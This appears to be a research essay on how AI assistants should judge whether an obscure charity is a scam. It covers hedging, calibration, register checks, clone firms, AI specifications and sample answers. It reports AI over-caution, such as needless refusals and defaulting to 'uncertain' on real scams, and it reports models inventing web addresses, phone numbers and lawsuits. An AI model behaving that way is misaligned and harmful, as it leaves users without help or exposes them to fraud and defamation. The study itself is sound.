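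Other hedges imply information that the assistant doesn't have. If nobody has questioned where Tarnmoor's donations go, an assistant that writes "Questions remain about where Tarnmoor's donations go" invents a suspicion while sounding careful. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argued that people who hear a leading question assume that the questioner has grounds for it, and so treat the question as evidence. *Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories* (2018) describes a study of around 1,000 people in which implication alone raised belief in false facts. The Munich court similarly forbade Google to assert even "indications" of fraud.

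Users may also take a mild word such as "possibly" to mean a higher probability than the assistant intends. According to the review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. "Possibly a scam" may therefore sound more likely than "possibly late", even if the assistant means the same probability in both.

Another mismatch has the opposite effect. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models attach higher probabilities to words like "unlikely" than people do. If a model uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance and its user takes it to mean 15%, the user will think the risk is lower than the model meant. It's hard to say which effect would be larger for a question about Tarnmoor, which is a reason not to rely much on a single word.

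Most of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked. In the same researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, initial trust was lower with percentages than with any other format, though the differences were small. Participants rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 against 3.62 out of 5).

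A percentage may not measure how likely an organisation is to be legitimate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence has more to do with how committed it is to its answer than with whether the answer is right. For an obscure charity like Tarnmoor, "85% likely to be legitimate" would mostly reflect the model's commitment to that answer. A percentage makes sense when it is based on data and the assistant says what that data is. Otherwise, "the website is eight months old and I found no published accounts" tells the donor more.

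### When declining does harm

Users dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 AI responses each, some correct, some false and some refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when people saw two refusals, but made no clear difference when they saw four. People also thought the system's other answers were no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

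This finding is a warning for anyone who trains assistants on user ratings, but it isn't a reason to give more verdicts. The study measured satisfaction, and a donor may be very satisfied with a false reassurance until they lose their money. The refusals also said, at most, that the AI had found too little or conflicting information. None suggested what to do next, so the study doesn't show how people would rate a useful refusal.

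Declining to give a verdict does more serious harm when the warning signs are plain. Suppose the donor writes that someone from Tarnmoor has phoned, wants the £200 in gift cards within the hour, and said not to tell the bank. If one scam in ten makes demands like that and one honest charity in 10,000 does, the likelihood ratio is 1,000, and a 10% prior probability of a scam rises to about 99%. "I can't determine whether Tarnmoor is a scam" would be a bad answer. The assistant should say that the request is a scam and that the donor shouldn't pay. It doesn't need to call Tarnmoor itself a scam, because the caller may be impersonating an honest charity.

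Making a model more willing to say "uncertain" can make it miss cases like this. Topcuoglu and colleagues asked nine models from 2024 or earlier to label 2,742 messages and posts as scam, clean or uncertain. One version of the instructions told the model to write the best argument for each side before choosing. With that version, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 79% of the truly uncertain items, up from 53%, but caught only 64% of the scams, down from 83%. Judging by its other scores, it labelled nearly all the scams it missed "uncertain". Current models are much stronger, but the same trade-off could reappear in any assistant whose developers push it towards caution.

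Specific warnings seem to work better than silence. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a simulated scam call in which some people got no alerts, others got one alert when the caller reached financial details, and others got an AI's prediction, at each stage, of what the scammer would say next. The AI's predictions raised suspicion the most. All the participants knew beforehand that the call might be a scam, and the researchers measured suspicion, not money lost, so the effect on real victims is uncertain.

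The cost rule can take account of a user who is about to pay. Let *q* be the chance that the user pays anyway after getting no verdict. Abstaining then costs *N* + *q* × *p* × *R*, because some of those users will pay a scammer, and the threshold for accusing becomes:

*p* > (*A* − *N*) / (*A* + *q* × *R*)

With the starting costs and *q* = 0, the threshold for calling an organisation a scam is 95%, as before. If half of users would pay anyway, it drops to 42%. Taken literally, this means the assistant should call some organisations scams even when they are more likely than not to be honest, which would be terrible for honest charities.

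A better response is to reduce *q*. The assistant can advise someone not to pay yet without accusing anyone, and that advice needs far less evidence than a verdict. Suppose paying a scammer does 50 times as much harm as a needless delay. Advising a delay is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. Tarnmoor's 10% is far too low to justify an accusation, but high enough that the donor should keep the £200 until they have checked the charity register.

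## Which official records can a user be pointed to, and what do they prove?

Most official records prove only a few facts. If the donor finds Tarnmoor on the charity register, they will know that a charity of that name exists and who its trustees are, but not whether the website asking for £200 belongs to that charity or whether the trustees are honest.

| Record | What an entry proves | What it leaves open | What absence means |
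|---|---|---|---|
| Company register | A company with this name, number and start date exists | Whether it trades, and whether it is honest | Little, unless the organisation claims to be a company |
| Charity register | A regulator accepted it as a charity | How it spends donations | Little for a tiny charity, a lot for a large one |
| Financial register | The firm may offer certain services | Whether the caller really works for the firm | A serious problem if the service needs a licence |
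| Regulator's warning list | A regulator had concerns about someone using that name | Often, whether anyone broke the law | Very little |
| Court records | Someone brought a case, or a court decided one | Whether an undecided claim is true | Very little |
| Domain registration | When the current registration of the web address began | Usually, who owns it | The address is probably wrong or inactive |

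### Company registers

Companies House publishes free data on UK companies, including their status, officers, filings and previous names. It has long warned in its guidance that an entry doesn't mean anyone has verified the information. But when the consumer organisation Which? surveyed more than 1,400 of its members before the recent reforms, 29% wrongly thought that Companies House checked directors' identity documents.

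Tax Policy Associates' *Who's behind the fake banks on Companies House?* (2025) describes UBS Group AG Ltd, a company registered in February 2023 that had nothing to do with the Swiss bank. The real UBS won an order from the Company Names Tribunal, and Companies House replaced the name with the company's number. Whoever controlled the company then renamed it Goldman Sachs Finance Ltd. The listed director may not exist, and Tax Policy Associates couldn't work out what the scheme was for. Anyone who looked up the new name would have found a genuine entry with officers and a London address.

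Since 18 November 2025, nobody has been able to form a UK company until its directors have verified their identity, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). People who own or control a new company have 14 days after it forms to verify theirs. If Tarnmoor's founders registered it as a company eight months ago, its directors had to pass this check. That makes them easier to trace, but someone with a verified identity can still intend to steal. Companies House also says the checks make impersonation much more difficult "but not impossible".

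The checks are less complete for older companies. About 90% of live companies had complied by November 2026, and Companies House plans to mark the entries of people who missed the deadline but has not yet started. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) adds that the government has set no date for including limited partnerships, or companies that act as directors of other companies. Addresses can be false too. Between March 2024 and May 2026, Companies House removed 145,000 registered office addresses that it suspected companies were using without consent. In March 2026, Tax Policy Associates reported that a flaw in the Companies House website had let outsiders change company and director details for five months.

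In the United States, companies register with individual states, so there is no national register to search. "Good standing" on a state register generally means a company has filed its reports and paid its fees. Many states don't publish the owners' names, and a firm that operates in Texas may have incorporated in Delaware.

Tarnmoor may not need to appear on a company register. The word "Trust" in its name suggests an unincorporated charitable trust, which has no entry at Companies House. Sole traders have no entry there either, so an honest one-person shop may be missing.

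### Charity registers

The Charity Commission regulates charities in England and Wales. A charity based there must usually register once its income exceeds £5,000 a year, according to the Commission's *How to register a charity (CC21b)*. A charitable incorporated organisation (CIO), a legal form designed for charities, must register whatever its income. The government considered raising the threshold but decided to keep it, according to the culture department's *Consultation on financial thresholds in charity law* (2025).

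Before accepting a charity, the Charity Commission reads its governing document, decides whether its purposes are charitable and checks that its trustees are eligible, partly through other agencies. This is considerably more than Companies House does, and lying in an application is a crime. But the Commission decides before the charity has spent most of its money, so registration can't show how the trustees will spend it.

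An honest eight-month-old charity could easily still be waiting to appear on the register. A charity that isn't a CIO generally has to show that its income exceeds £5,000 before it can register, and the Commission may take up to 45 working days just to ask for more information. Twenty-six donations of £200 in a year would take Tarnmoor over £5,000, so an appeal with any success should soon lead to registration. But if Tarnmoor's website claims that it raised £60,000 last winter, or calls it a CIO, its absence from the register seriously contradicts the website, and the donor should ask about it.

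Some much larger charities can be missing from the register too. Some churches, Scout groups and armed forces funds are "excepted", which means they don't have to register if their income is £100,000 or less, though the Charity Commission still regulates them. Most English universities are exempt because another body regulates them. A registered charity may also have no accounts on the register, since most charities with an income of £25,000 or less don't have to send them in.

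In Scotland, an organisation generally can't call itself a charity unless it is on the Scottish register, however small it is. If Tarnmoor were Scottish, its absence from the register would be a much stronger warning than in England.

American donors can look up a charity with the search tool run by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. An entry in its main list, Publication 78, shows that gifts to the charity are tax-deductible, but not that the charity is effective or honest. The IRS says the list may omit churches, public charities that normally receive no more than $5,000 a year, and local branches covered by a parent body's exemption.

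The tool can also make an honest charity look bad. A charity that files no annual return for three years automatically loses its exempt status, and its name goes on a public list. *The Tax Exempt Organization Search Tool*, from the IRS, says the name stays there even after the exemption is restored. An assistant that finds a charity on this list should look for a later letter of reinstatement and describe any lapse as a failure to file returns.

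### Financial registers and warning lists

Absence from an official register is most informative in finance, because almost every firm that sells financial services in the UK must be authorised or registered by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). A firm that is only registered can't sell products that require authorisation, and its customers are unlikely to get compensation if it fails. The FCA's *How to check a firm or individual is authorised* (2023) recommends the FCA Firm Checker, which shows whether a firm has permission for the service it is offering. The FCA says using an authorised firm greatly reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

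A firm may be missing from the Firm Checker because it is a fraud, because the FCA cancelled its authorisation, or, as Which? notes, because the FCA doesn't regulate what it sells. The fuller Financial Services Register shows cancelled authorisations, so it can help tell these cases apart. A missing entry is alarming for an investment manager but expected for a coat shop.

A warning list can give a user strong evidence against a listed firm but little assurance about an unlisted one. The FCA's Warning List had 19,183 entries at the page's last update, and the FCA cautions that an unlisted firm may still be a scam because unauthorised firms often change their names.

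US users can check the PAUSE list of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It names firms that falsely claim to be registered or based in the United States, firms that impersonate real ones, and fake regulators. The law firm Olshan's *PAUSE* explains that, for each soliciting firm on the list, the SEC checks that no US securities firm has registered under that name. But the SEC says that being listed doesn't mean it has found a violation of securities law. An assistant can therefore accurately say that the SEC lists a firm as making false claims about its registration, but not that the SEC found the firm guilty of fraud.

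A user can look up an individual broker on BrokerCheck, which is run by FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. It shows a broker's registrations, past employers, disciplinary history and customer disputes, some of which are unproven allegations. A missing name matters if the person sells shares for a living, but not if they are raising money for a village hall.

I-SCAN offers the widest search. IOSCO (2025), the association of securities regulators, launched the portal to let anyone check for warnings from around the world. IOSCO members contribute warnings voluntarily, and Regulation Tomorrow (2025) notes that the list is incomplete, so finding nothing there adds little reassurance.

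### How clones borrow a genuine record

A clone firm passes a careless register check because the record it points to is real. The FCA's *Clone firms and individuals* (2016) describes fraudsters who use a genuine firm's name, address and reference number, or copy its website and change only the phone number. Some send the victim to the real firm's website while contacting them from a different email address. If the victim notices that the details don't match, the fraudster may claim the register is out of date. The FCA considers this unlikely because it updates the register about every 24 hours.

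One FCA warning concerns fraudsters posing as "UK Finance Online Limited", a real company that the FCA had previously authorised and that has a registered office in Shropshire. The fraudsters used its name and office address but gave out their own phone number and email addresses, so only the contact details distinguish them from the real company. An assistant that reads only the warning's heading, which contains the real company's name, could accuse the victim of the impersonation, while one that finds only the company's entry at Companies House could endorse the fraudsters.

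Matching a name or registration number proves almost nothing, because anyone can copy them from a public register. It is more useful to check whether the person asking for money can be reached through the contact details on the record. If they can, the user is dealing with the registered firm, but this does not show that the firm is honest, since firms supply their own contact details to the FCA.

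### Courts, domain records and reviews

Court records are often slow to search and easy to misread. A complaint filed in a US court proves only that someone made an allegation, so a user needs a judgment or conviction to show that a court reached a decision. Federal cases are in a paid database called PACER, and each state has its own system. In England and Wales, the National Archives publishes many judgments for free, but far from all. A separate register lists unpaid court debts, which are a sign of money trouble but not necessarily fraud.

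Finding no court cases or complaints against an organisation is weak evidence that it is honest. Court records are much better for checking a specific claim. When Google's AI said that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River Electric, searching the court's records was the right way to check whether this was true.

A domain lookup shows when the current registration of a web address began, which company sold the address and, rarely these days, the owner's name. The date is mainly useful for checking what the organisation claims about its history.

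Complaint sites and review scores are weaker evidence than all of these. The sites seldom establish whether a complaint is true, customers with strong feelings are more likely to write, and fraudsters can post fake praise for themselves. Britain and the United States have banned fake reviews, but a ban is unlikely to deter someone already committing fraud. An average score of 4.8 from twelve reviews deserves almost no weight. Reviews are more useful for details that the user can check elsewhere. If several people say that a charity asked them to pay into a personal account, a donor can check the name on the account they have been given.

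### Which register, and who should look?

The right register depends on where the organisation is based and what it does. A charity in Leeds and one in Glasgow have different regulators, and an investment firm that targets British customers usually needs the FCA's permission even if its office is in Cyprus. The assistant can sometimes guess which register applies from the currency or address on the website, but a fraudster can choose these to mislead people.

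If the user hasn't mentioned the country or the activity, the assistant should ask for it, along with any registration number. One short question is enough, such as "Which country is it registered in, and what is it asking you to pay for?" Otherwise the assistant might search the English register for a Scottish charity, find nothing, and worry the donor needlessly. If the user doesn't know, the assistant can start with the most likely register and say what it has assumed.

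Some assistants can look up the record themselves. Companies House offers a free programming interface that returns live data, and the IRS lets anyone download its lists. A&O Shearman's *IOSCO statement on the role of platform providers and combatting online harm* (2025) reports that IOSCO encouraged online platforms to use I-SCAN in May 2025. This suggests that regulators don't expect consumers to do all the checking. An assistant can compare registration numbers and trace former names in seconds, and a user in a hurry may never open the register.

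The user has information the assistant lacks, such as the phone number that called them, the letter they received and the name on the bank account. It is usually best for the assistant to find the official entry, give the entry's number and the date of the search, and link to it so the user can compare the details.

The assistant must not confuse finding no entry in a register with being unable to search it. An ordinary web search that doesn't bring up an entry counts as being unable to search the register, because search engines don't cover every page of every register. Even a search of the register itself can miss an entry. The IRS tool doesn't recognise an organisation's popular name, and its main list omits trading names, so a search for the name on a charity's posters may fail when a search for its legal name would succeed.

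### Wrong web addresses and phone numbers

Sending the user to a register or a regulator helps only if the directions are right. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked a language model where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that 34% of the 131 hostnames the model gave didn't belong to the brand in question. Nearly 30% of the 131 were unregistered, parked or otherwise inactive, and about 5% belonged to unrelated businesses.

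Most of these errors could therefore have enabled fraud, but nobody had yet used them for it. A criminal who predicts which addresses a model will invent can buy them and wait for users to visit. When Netcraft asked Perplexity for the login page of Wells Fargo, a large US bank, however, the first source it gave was already a phishing link. The main test used GPT-4.1, according to SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say*. Newer models have long since replaced it, so the current error rate may be much lower.

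Phone numbers have a similar problem. In *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, Seer Interactive, a marketing agency that sells related services, tested seven AI products with 178 questions about brands' phone numbers. The products gave a number 91% of the time, but only 64% of those numbers appeared on the brand's customer service pages. The other 36% aren't necessarily scams, or even wrong, because a hotel chain, for example, may have several working numbers. Seer's accuracy figures for individual products range from 68% to 89%, so they must measure something different from the overall 64%, which is lower than all of them.

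Seer also found that when a product cited a page for a phone number, the number was on that page 93% of the time. But 59% of the cited sources were third-party sites, including directories and complaint sites where the public can post. An assistant therefore has to check that the number appears on the cited page and also know who controls that page.

A wrong phone number is worse than most factual errors because the user can't discover the mistake by calling it, since a scammer who answers will claim to be the bank. So an assistant should give a phone number, web address or account number only if it has just read it in an official register or on the organisation's confirmed website. Otherwise, it should leave the detail out and suggest somewhere safe to find it, such as the back of a bank card.

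The source must also be independent of whoever is under suspicion. Calling the number on Tarnmoor's website can't establish whether Tarnmoor is genuine. The same rule applies to the addresses of the registers. The SEC added four bogus regulators to its list in a single update in June 2024, and a fake regulator can easily offer a fake register that shows every fraud as fully licensed. Developers can avoid much of this risk by giving the assistant a list of register addresses that staff have checked, so it never has to recall one from memory.

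### Checking Tarnmoor, in order

Suppose the donor says that Tarnmoor claims to be based in England. These checks start with those most likely to settle the matter, and the donor should keep the £200 until all the checks are finished.

1. Ask Tarnmoor for its full legal name, its legal form and its charity number. An honest charity that hasn't registered should be able to explain why.
2. Search the Charity Commission's register by number and then by name. If the number belongs to a different charity, don't pay.
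3. If Tarnmoor is there, compare its website address with the one on the register. Then contact the charity using the details on the register, and ask whether it is running this appeal and whether the bank account is its own.
4. If Tarnmoor isn't there, work out whether it should be. A CIO should, and so should a charity that has been raising well over £5,000 a year, unless it is excepted or exempt.
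5. Compare what Tarnmoor says about its history with the date of its web address and, if it claims to be a company, with its entry at Companies House.
6. Look for regulators' warnings and news reports, and count only those that match this Tarnmoor's number, address or website.

The third check does the most to rule out a copied website. For a £200 donation, searching court records probably isn't worth the effort, though it would be for someone about to invest their savings. If Tarnmoor is too small to register and nobody independent can vouch for it, the checks won't settle whether it is a scam, and the donor may prefer to give elsewhere.

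### If the money has already gone

Someone in the UK who has already paid should call their bank at once, using the number on their card, because the bank may be able to stop or recover the payment. If the refund rules for scam transfers apply, victims generally have 13 months from the last payment to claim. Victims should also report the crime to the police through Report Fraud, or directly to Police Scotland if they live in Scotland. They should report a fake charity to the Charity Commission as well, and a fake investment firm to the FCA.

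In the United States, too, victims should call their bank or card company first. They can then report the fraud to the FTC and, if it happened online, to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims anywhere should be wary of anyone who contacts them afterwards and offers to recover the money for a fee, because fraudsters often target the same people twice.

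## What should the answer say, and how would a written specification put it?

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes one called Claude's constitution. Each describes how the company wants its models to behave, and both companies use their documents in training. Neither document appears to contain a rule on when to call a named organisation a scam, so anything they imply about Tarnmoor has to come from their general guidance on honesty, uncertainty and harm.

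The models do not always behave as the two documents specify. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) includes a similar warning about Claude. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe the tests OpenAI uses to check how well its models follow the Spec.

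### What the Model Spec implies

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026, built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty, human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both are reasons to give the donor evidence and a next step rather than just a "yes" or "no". Care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected, which should include Tarnmoor as well as the donor.

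OpenAI's version from a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) has more detailed guidance on uncertainty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists the main changes and finds the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. The older wording is therefore still a reasonable guide, although OpenAI may have changed individual lines.

In the 2025 text, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking gives only the order, so it doesn't settle when to risk a verdict. If no answer scores 0, a hedged right answer scores 1 and a hedged wrong answer scores −1, "Tarnmoor is probably legitimate" is worth saying whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a hedged wrong answer instead scores −19, which also fits the ranking, the same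 statement has to be more than 95% likely to be right.

OpenAI's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty whenever that would, or should, influence what the user does, which covers almost anyone deciding whether to pay. The model should also be more careful when a mistake could have serious consequences, but here OpenAI mentions only the consequences for the user, not for Tarnmoor. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI lists inaccurate and damaging information about a person as a risk. The 2026 value of care seems broad enough to protect an organisation too.

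OpenAI also wants the factual content of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, so "Is Tarnmoor a scam?" and "Is Tarnmoor legitimate?" should get the same account of the evidence.

Some of OpenAI's worked examples are close to the Tarnmoor case. In one, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that the label is unreadable and ask for the name. OpenAI rejects both "I can't answer that" and a guess that the pill is ibuprofen, which are equivalent to a bare abstention and a confident verdict. In another, a user asks for a hash (a string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of text) that the model hasn't memorised. The model should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can calculate the hash. The charity register is the equivalent tool for the donor.

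OpenAI also covers ambiguous names. Asked about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the one in New York and mention the assumption. Asked for the roster of "the giants", it should ask which team the user means unless it has a good reason to pick one. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do compared with the bother of a question. Confusing Tarnmoor with a disgraced charity of a similar name would do a lot of harm, so the assistant should ask for a web address or charity number.

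According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes help here. A donor who asks "Why did the regulator shut Tarnmoor down?" assumes that it did. If the assistant found no sign of a closure, it should correct that assumption before discussing anything else. If it can't open the charity register, it should say so.

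The 2025 text comes closest to covering judgements of legitimacy in its guidance for assistants that act on a user's behalf. When asking the user to confirm a sensitive or irreversible action, the assistant should explain who will receive the information and "whether the recipient appears trustworthy". OpenAI doesn't explain there how the assistant should judge this, which is the difficult part with an obscure charity.

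### What the constitution implies

Anthropic puts more weight on explaining its reasons and leaves more to Claude's judgement. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue.

In the January 2026 text, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and to share relevant information by default. It also asks Claude not to be deliberately vague, and adds that openly declining to answer need not be vague. For example, Claude could decline clearly by saying "I can't tell from this whether Tarnmoor is a scam." A reply like "There are a few things to be aware of with Tarnmoor" is vague and could make an honest charity sound guilty.

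Anthropic treats over-caution as harmful and lists needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms among its signs. It would be over-cautious to advise a donor to consult a lawyer before giving £200, or to refuse to mention a regulator's published warning in case it damages the organisation.

The constitution also gives Claude reason to protect organisations that users ask about. Anthropic wants Claude to act like a conscientious professional, who doesn't harm third parties on a client's behalf, and to consider how likely, severe and widespread a harm would be. A false accusation repeated to every user who asks would be widespread. But these considerations don't set a threshold for making an accusation, so two careful readers could reach different answers about the same charity.

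### Easy examples and hard cases

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Spec is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers". An answer is overdetermined when several principles support it, so the example doesn't show which principle should take priority when they conflict.

If the donor were told to pay in gift cards within the hour, honesty, harm minimisation and care would each be reason enough to tell them not to pay. The original case is harder because a search finds only Tarnmoor's own website. Concern for the donor favours a strong warning, while concern for the charity favours avoiding anything that sounds like an accusation. Respect for the donor's agency favours giving them the facts, but the assistant has hardly any.

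Easy examples catch gross failures, but a model that had learned only from them could recognise a gift-card scam and still have no settled way to answer whether a little-known organisation is a scam. A specification for scam questions should therefore include this harder case and explain how to resolve it.

### A proposed rule

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that little independent guidance exists on writing model specifications. The following draft is a proposal and does not come from OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer.

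1. Apply this rule when a user asks whether a named organisation is a scam, or seems unsure about one and is about to give it money or personal documents.
2. By default, give no verdict. Report what you found, who published it and what is missing, then suggest the check most likely to settle the matter.
3. Call the organisation a scam only if a court or regulator has found that it committed fraud, and some detail besides the name confirms that the finding is about this organisation. Report warnings and press investigations as what they are.
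4. Call the organisation legitimate only if several independent sources have documented its work. Then explain how the user can check that they are really dealing with it.
5. If a demand is plainly fraudulent, such as one for gift cards and secrecy from the bank, call the demand a scam and tell the user not to pay. Do not assume that the named organisation made it.
6. If the user is about to pay, begin with advice about the payment.
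7. Do not treat an unfamiliar name or an empty web search as a sign of fraud or of honesty. Absence from a register matters only if the organisation should be on it.
8. Give the same assessment whether the user asks if the organisation is a scam or if it is legitimate.

The second point is the default because an assistant can rarely be sure enough about an obscure organisation to justify a verdict. The next three points are exceptions to that default.

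The third point is deliberately strict. Its main drawback is that a fraud may take money for months before any court or regulator acts, and until then the assistant would not call it a scam. This is tolerable because the assistant can still advise the user not to pay, which requires much less evidence. It can also pass on what others have found, such as ProPublica's conclusions about Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, which would put off most investors without any verdict from the assistant.

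The fourth point keeps the rule from producing absurd answers about well-known organisations. If someone asks whether the Red Cross is a scam, the assistant should say that it isn't and explain how to reach its real website, because fraudsters prefer to impersonate organisations that people trust.

Anthropic's approach suggests an objection to the whole list. In the constitution, it warns that a narrow rule can teach a model something broader than its authors intended. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, which might teach Claude to care more about covering itself than about the person. "Always send the user to a register" could have the same effect. A version in Anthropic's style would start from the reasons:

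> The person asking may be about to lose money, and the organisation can't reply to what you say. Tell them what you know and how you know it. Help them find out more before they do anything they can't undo.

The version that gives reasons can also be applied to cases the list leaves out, such as a question about a landlord or a plumber. The list is easier to test, because two people can usually agree on whether an answer followed it. A developer could reasonably publish the reasons above the list and tell the model to use them when no point on the list applies.

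### Five answers about Tarnmoor

The good answers below follow the proposed rule. All the facts in them are invented, and Tarnmoor claims to be based in England.

When the assistant can't search, it could write:

> I don't recognise Tarnmoor Relief Trust, and I can't search the web in this conversation. I don't recognise most small or new charities, so that doesn't tell you whether this one is honest. You can look it up on the Charity Commission's register. I'd hold on to the £200 until you have.

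"I don't recognise" is accurate because it describes the model's memory, whereas "I have no record of it" would suggest that the assistant had searched some files. The second sentence is there because many donors would otherwise take the first as a warning. "In this conversation" is included so that the donor knows the same assistant might be able to search with a different setting.

A bad answer would be "There is no charity called Tarnmoor Relief Trust, which is a major red flag." The model can't establish from memory that no such charity exists, and it shouldn't treat its own lack of information as evidence against the charity.

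When a search finds only Tarnmoor's own website, the assistant could write:

> Tarnmoor describes itself as a relief charity, but I found nothing about it from anyone else. Its web address dates from April, which could fit either a genuine new charity or a fake one. You could ask for its charity number, or why it doesn't have one, and check that the register lists the same website. I'd wait to give until you've done that.

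"Describes itself as" makes clear that the claim is the organisation's own. The answer says in one sentence that Tarnmoor could be a genuine charity or a fake one, because the evidence fits both. It avoids "I couldn't verify Tarnmoor", which a donor could easily take to mean that Tarnmoor had failed a check. The request for a registration number allows for an honest charity that is too small to register.

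The bad version is "Tarnmoor Relief Trust is a UK charity that provides emergency aid. I found no complaints about it." The first sentence repeats the website's claims as fact. The second may be true, but a lack of complaints is almost no reassurance about a charity this new.

Now suppose that the Charity Commission has issued a warning, and the web address in it matches the one the donor provided:

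> I wouldn't send the £200. On 14 November the Charity Commission warned people not to donate through this website. The warning doesn't name whoever runs the site, so someone may have copied an honest charity's name. If you've already paid, it's best to call your bank now on the number on your card.

The advice comes first because the evidence now supports it strongly. The answer includes the regulator's name and the date of the warning so that the donor can find it. It limits the accusation to the website because that is what the regulator warned about. "Tarnmoor is run by criminals" would go beyond the warning, and "Some concerns exist, so you may wish to do further research" would obscure it.

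If the name were the only match, the assistant should write that the regulator has warned about a charity called Tarnmoor, that the assistant can't yet tell whether this is the same one, and that the donor should compare the web addresses before paying.

Anonymous complaints need different wording:

> I found three anonymous posts on one forum from people who say they gave to Tarnmoor and never heard back. I can't tell whether the posts are true or whether three different people wrote them. I found no official warnings. I'd check the charity register before giving anything.

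A good answer gives the number of posts and repeats the actual complaint, which fits a fraud but also fits a volunteer who handles email poorly. "Multiple donors report being scammed by Tarnmoor" could describe three posts or three hundred, and it adds an accusation that none of the posters made. A good answer also doesn't suggest writing to Tarnmoor to see whether anyone replies, because a fraudster has good reason to answer a would-be donor promptly.

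Leaving the posts out would be a mistake too. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a lie of omission. Three anonymous posts are weak evidence, but a donor who found them later would reasonably wonder why the assistant hadn't mentioned them.

The last donor has a banking app open and is about to make the transfer:

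> I'd wait before sending it, because nothing I've found shows who owns that bank account. You could look for Tarnmoor on the Charity Commission's register, call the number listed there, and ask whether the account is theirs. If you can't find it or can't get through, I'd keep the money for now, since a genuine charity will still be glad of your £200 tomorrow.

The first sentence has to be useful on its own, since the donor may not read any further. The word "yet" makes the advice temporary, so it doesn't accuse anyone. The last sentence is meant to counter any pressure to hurry. A bad answer would spend six paragraphs balancing Tarnmoor's strengths and weaknesses before recommending caution.

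The donor may decide to pay anyway. In the part of the October 2026 Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to raise consequences that a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz reads this as an instruction to warn people about a bad choice and then let them make it. That seems right for a £200 donation, and one clear warning is enough. The assistant shouldn't invent stronger evidence if the warning fails.

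### "I found no record" and "there is no record"

The assistant should match its wording to what it did. If it searched and found nothing, it should say "I found no record" rather than "there is no record", because establishing that no record exists is much harder.

| What the assistant did | What it can accurately write |
|---|---|
| Relied on memory | "I don't recognise the name." |
| Searched the web | "My web search found nothing about Tarnmoor except its own site." |
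| Tried the register, but the page failed to load | "I couldn't open the charity register, so I haven't checked it." |
| Searched the register by name | "I searched the register for 'Tarnmoor Relief Trust' today and found no match. It may be there under another name." |
| Searched the register by number | "The register has no charity with the number on Tarnmoor's website." |

Only the last row comes close to "there is no record", and it covers just one number on one register. The assistant should not write that Tarnmoor is unregistered unless the Charity Commission has confirmed it.

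Finding no match on the register should worry the donor more if the search was by number than if it was by name. Suppose Tarnmoor claims to be registered, 10% of similar charities that claim this are fraudulent, and none of the fraudulent ones is on the register. Suppose also that a search by name misses 10% of the honest ones, because they registered under a different legal name, and a search by number misses 1%. Finding no match by name is then 10 times as likely for a fraudulent charity as for an honest one, which raises the probability of fraud from 10% to about 53%. Finding no match by number is 100 times as likely for a fraudulent charity as for an honest one, which raises the probability to about 92%.

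Those figures are invented, and real frauds sometimes copy a genuine number, which would make searching by number less useful. But "I found no match" could describe either result, so the assistant needs to say which search it ran. If a page fails to load, the probability should stay at 10%.

The answer should also say when the assistant looked, because a charity may join the register next week or a regulator may issue a warning tomorrow. Without a date, a donor who rereads the answer later, or a friend who is sent it, can't tell how old the information is.

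### What a bank could change

Many people reach a model through another company's product, such as a bank's app. The company that builds the product is the operator, which OpenAI calls the developer. The operator can give the model instructions that the customer never sees.

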